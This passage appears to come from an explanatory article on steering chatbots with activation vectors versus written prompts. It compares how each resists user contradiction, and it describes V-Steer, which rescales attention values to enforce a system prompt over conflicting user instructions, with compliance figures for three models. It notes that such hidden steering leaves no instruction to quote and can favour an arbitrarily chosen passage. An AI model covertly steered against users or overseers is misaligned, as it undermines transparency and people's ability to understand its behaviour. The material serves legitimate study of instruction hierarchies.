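For now, staff investigating the visitor's complaint shouldn't rely on asking the chatbot whether someone is steering it, because an ordinary model's "no" is weak evidence and a "yes" could have several causes.

### When the user contradicts the guidance

A user can work against the guidance without seeing it. Bao and colleagues also compared prompting with steering on requests to avoid the concept, and counted a response as a success if it included the concept anyway.

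Written prompts resisted contradiction least. Full-sequence steering at full strength, with vectors trained on pairs of replies, resisted it most but caused the heavy loss of accuracy seen in the maths tests. Prompt-only steering gave a better balance between resistance and accuracy, and it resisted contradiction better than a written prompt did.

A likely reason is that contradicting a written instruction can both make the behaviour less likely directly and lead the model to disregard the instruction. Contradicting a full-sequence vector can have only the first effect, because the software adds the vector at every token whatever the user writes.

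Two methods that look equally strong can respond very differently to the same contradictory request. In an invented example, a behaviour starts at log-odds of −4, and either a prompt or a steering vector adds 7, which gives 3, or a probability of 95 per cent. Suppose the request subtracts 2. With the vector, the total would be 1, or 73 per cent. If the request also cut the prompt's contribution from 7 to 1, the total with the prompt would be −5, or less than 1 per cent.

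Whether users should be able to override guidance depends on the guidance. If the health website must never recommend a dose of a prescription drug, the operator wants the model to follow that rule even when a visitor keeps asking. But a visitor who has trouble following a three-sentence answer has a good reason to ask for a longer one, and a model that ignores the request is less helpful. In Bao and colleagues' test, the model that obeyed the user's latest instruction got the lower score, although many operators would want that behaviour.

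A written instruction can include an exception, such as "Answer briefly unless the visitor asks for more detail". A constant steering vector pushes towards brevity even when the visitor asks for more. The operator can add software that detects such requests and turns the vector off, but the exception then depends on how well the software recognises them. The visitor also finds it harder to complain about a vector, because the model has no instruction to quote when it fails to give the detail requested.

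### Enforcing a written rule from inside

An operator can also keep a written rule and use an internal edit to give it more weight. Developers usually train chat models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user, who outranks text from documents or tools. Models often break this order. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, published in July 2026, tries to restore it with V-Steer, the method that scales cached values.

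V-Steer first runs the model over the whole prompt to find the most likely first token of the reply. For each attention head, it calculates how much the system instruction and the conflicting user instruction contribute to that token's logit. In heads where the user instruction contributes more, it scales up the cached values of the system instruction and scales down those of the user instruction. For example, if the system instruction contributes 1 and the user instruction contributes 3, doubling the system instruction's values and halving the user instruction's changes the contributions to 2 and 1.5. V-Steer makes this edit once, before the reply begins.

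The table shows how often three models followed a system instruction that conflicted with the user's. The results are from the test variant that used simple instructions framed as part of a task. The emphasised version adds a sentence saying the model must always follow the instruction.

| Model | System instruction | Emphasised instruction | V-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.6% | 10.8% | 85.6% |
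| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.1% | 11.8% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.9% | 31.7% | 92.0% |

The improvement is very large, and rewording the prompt helped far less. But the software has to identify the conflicting passages. When the instructions were more elaborate, using a simpler rule to find those passages cut Llama-3.1-8B's compliance from 79.2 to 49.0 per cent.

V-Steer also enforces whichever passage its software treats as privileged, whether or not that passage deserves priority. In another experiment, the user's message contained two conflicting requirements, one of which was marked as having higher authority, for example because it came from a chief executive rather than an intern. Llama-3.1-8B followed the higher authority 42.1 per cent of the time. With V-Steer set to favour the other requirement, this fell to 14.9 per cent.

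For the health website, this arrangement keeps the dose rule readable and makes it harder to override. The operator would still have to log which passages the software strengthened or weakened, because the text alone wouldn't explain why the model ignored a visitor's request. The operator could also add exceptions to the strengthened instruction, but would need to test that the software doesn't treat a visitor who invokes one as contradicting the rule.
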